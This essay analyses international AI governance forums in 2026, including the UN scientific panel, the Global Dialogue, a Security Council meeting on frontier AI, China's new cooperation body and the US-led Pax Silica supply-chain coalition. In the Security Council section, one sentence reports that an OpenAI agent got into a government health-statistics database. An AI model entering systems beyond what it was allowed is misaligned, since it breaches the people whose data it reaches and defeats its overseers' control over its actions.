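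The Dialogue has one advantage over the AI summit series. The General Assembly fixed the Dialogue's subjects and yearly schedule, so a host with other interests cannot simply drop safety from the agenda. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea.

### The Security Council, 23 September

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems. France argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would make it a matter of international peace and security. On the same day, Australia's prime minister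 disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The Council can bind every UN member, unlike the panel or the Dialogue. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution, and their ministers and ambassadors did not sound close to agreeing on one. Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal weight for development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The British foreign secretary wanted more transparency from AI companies. Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide how.

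Russia had helped found the Chinese-led organisation two months earlier, but its position on national control was fairly close to that of the United States. A government's choice of forum therefore doesn't reliably show which rules it would accept.

The invited speakers were more specific. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Proposals from Dario Amodei of Anthropic included narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

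Amodei's suggestion is the easiest to imagine as a Council resolution. In 2004 the Council unanimously required all states to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction, and a new resolution could require states to stop these groups from getting help with such weapons from AI models. The Trump administration has also accepted a UN role on this subject. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* records that in 2025 Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the treaty banning biological weapons, and said the UN could be constructive on such projects. But no government has published a draft, and a resolution would still leave each state to decide what its developers must do.

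### The call for a framework within a year

In September, Guterres urged governments to work towards a framework for managing AI risks. He repeated the appeal on 23 November at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, this time asking them to finish within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he thought the framework needed a shared understanding of new risks, credible and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), the suggested starting point is for countries to agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

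The framework Guterres asked for is considerably closer to the Bletchley agenda than anything the Dialogue's co-chairs found in July. It also overlaps with the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' idea of an international institution. But a secretary-general can only ask, and Guterres did not name a body to write the framework or say whether it should be binding. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the November 2027 deadline and may not consider it important. Governments could start on a text at the New York session of the Dialogue or the Geneva summit, both of which fall before the deadline.

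### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed its own international body in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced it would join. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China says the organisation's purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI.

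That purpose is wide enough to include safety, but AsiaOne's report mentions no model testing, incident reporting or other safety function. Some founders probably want mainly Chinese models, training and computing power. China's wider proposals combine help for developing countries with human control of AI, so a safety programme would fit them. Until the organisation announces one, it should not count as an institution for AI safety.

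American officials treat the organisation as part of the same problem as the UN. Guterres treats it as compatible with the UN; he attended the signing and spoke the next day at the conference that followed. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) quotes him as saying there that a technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity", which is also an argument against leaving governance to a body with 29 members.

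### Pax Silica is about supply chains

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition of trusted partners that would compete with China over the supply chains behind AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). The coalition's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The supply chain includes chips, energy and the minerals that both need.

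By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica included 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At its Washington summit in June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told them that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

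Only ten countries signed the next text, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). None is in the EU. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

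"AI security" in that headline refers to keeping sensitive technology from people who should not have it, above all in China. The signatories did not promise to find out whether their own companies' models are dangerous. The declaration's main concern would include the theft of a model, but not a paying customer's use of the same model to design a pathogen. Preventing theft helps safety, because thieves could remove a model's safeguards, but it is a small part of the subject.

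*A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a reply to the declaration in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of forming an exclusive bloc. It also quotes a Spanish think tank's description of the original Pax Silica text as principles "still without an implementation mechanism". That description dates from January, before the signatories planned any working groups.

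| Body | Members | Purpose | Powers | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Publishes reports | Considerable, including loss of control |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Exchange practices and look for common approaches | Discussion, with a co-chairs' summary | On the agenda, but little in the first results |
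| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | International peace and security | Can bind all UN members | One meeting on frontier AI, no decision |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 founders | Cooperation and global governance of AI | None reported so far | None reported so far |
| Pax Silica | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Secure AI supply chains, compete with China | Voluntary coordination | Protection of technology, no testing of models |

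### The American objection to the UN

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Part of the objection is the familiar argument that rules would slow American companies, and part concerns who would write them. The White House's AI plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and the United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly.

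Kratsios's fear of drift has some basis in the history of climate negotiations. Governments set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988, agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and added binding targets at Kyoto in 1997. An American official who disliked that outcome could easily see a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI as first steps toward binding rules.

AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, adds that bodies that need consensus are too slow for a technology that changes this quickly, and that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions. The point about enforcement is hard to reconcile with the fear of global control, since a body that cannot enforce its rules poses little threat to American developers. The two objections are consistent only if the United States would obey UN rules and China would not, which is a real worry about any agreement without verification.

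The policy also has a disadvantage for Washington. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* observes that the administration has tried to reduce the role of international bodies instead of leading them. If American diplomats stay away from the drafting, Chinese diplomats will find it easier to shape what the UN says.

### The developing-country case for it

The UN is open to the 119 countries that, by France's count, had been left out of every major AI initiative. Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that all 193 members would "have a seat at the table" for the first time. People in these countries use frontier models and can be harmed by them, so it is hard to argue that their governments should have no part in setting the rules.

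Developing countries also want resources. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, calls for financing and measurable progress on existing promises. In Bridgetown, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give each country a basic level of computing power. Part of this demand is about safety as well as growth, because a ministry can hardly test a model it cannot run. The same participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, so Bridgetown is a better guide than New Delhi to combining safety with growth.

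Taking part in international talks still gives a country little influence over AI developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the rivalry between the United States and China and private companies' control of most AI capabilities are obstacles to the UN taking a leading role. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, thinks binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate, Tech Policy Press reports. He expects national rules applied globally to fill the gap, but small countries have no vote on other countries' rules.

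### Do overlapping forums weaken cooperation?

A government that can choose among many forums can avoid those that require burdensome safeguards, join one that requires only light ones, and still tell voters that it is cooperating on AI safety. China and the United States both fit this pattern fairly well. China has endorsed broad principles but not the texts on testing, and the United States promotes a statement on opportunity while rejecting UN oversight.

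Most other governments have not had to choose. Science and Technology Daily cites a September CSIS report which found that many middle powers were "joining everything". Membership of the American group, Pax Silica, did not stop governments from asking for safeguards elsewhere. Finland and Norway were members by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and three months later they asked for mandatory testing of frontier models. The EU was also a member when it began enforcing its AI Act on American developers in August. At least five of the ten San Francisco signatories had joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal or the Paris Call.

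Having several forums has also allowed some work to continue. India's drafters left the UN bodies out of the New Delhi declaration, but the Dialogue still met in July because the General Assembly had already created it. The declaration also left out severe risks, which the Security Council discussed seven months later. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking quickly.

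The UN has worked better as a fallback for discussion and science than for work that demands more of governments. No UN body took over the risk thresholds that the summits abandoned, and none runs joint tests. Overlapping meetings also strain small governments, because the same few officials may have to attend those in Washington in June, Geneva in early July and Shanghai a week later.

So far, countries' freedom to pick the easiest venue has done limited damage, mainly because no forum has demanded much. The danger would grow if a forum imposed real duties, since reluctant members could then move their cooperation to a less demanding one. The Montreal Protocol's founders dealt with this problem by restricting trade with non-members. Among the AI groups, Pax Silica is best placed to do something similar, because its members control much of the chip supply and could make testing and incident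 reporting a condition of access to chips. Its American leaders have shown no interest in using it that way.

Separate forums could do the most harm in incident reporting. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal, the Paris Call and the US-China channel would all involve some exchange of warnings, but none has an agreed definition of a serious incident. If each adopts its own, a breach that counts in one may not count in another, and a country outside all three may receive no warning. The common definition Bengio has requested would let officials pass warnings between groups without a single body running everything. The Dialogue could take up that request in New York in May, which would require very little of governments.
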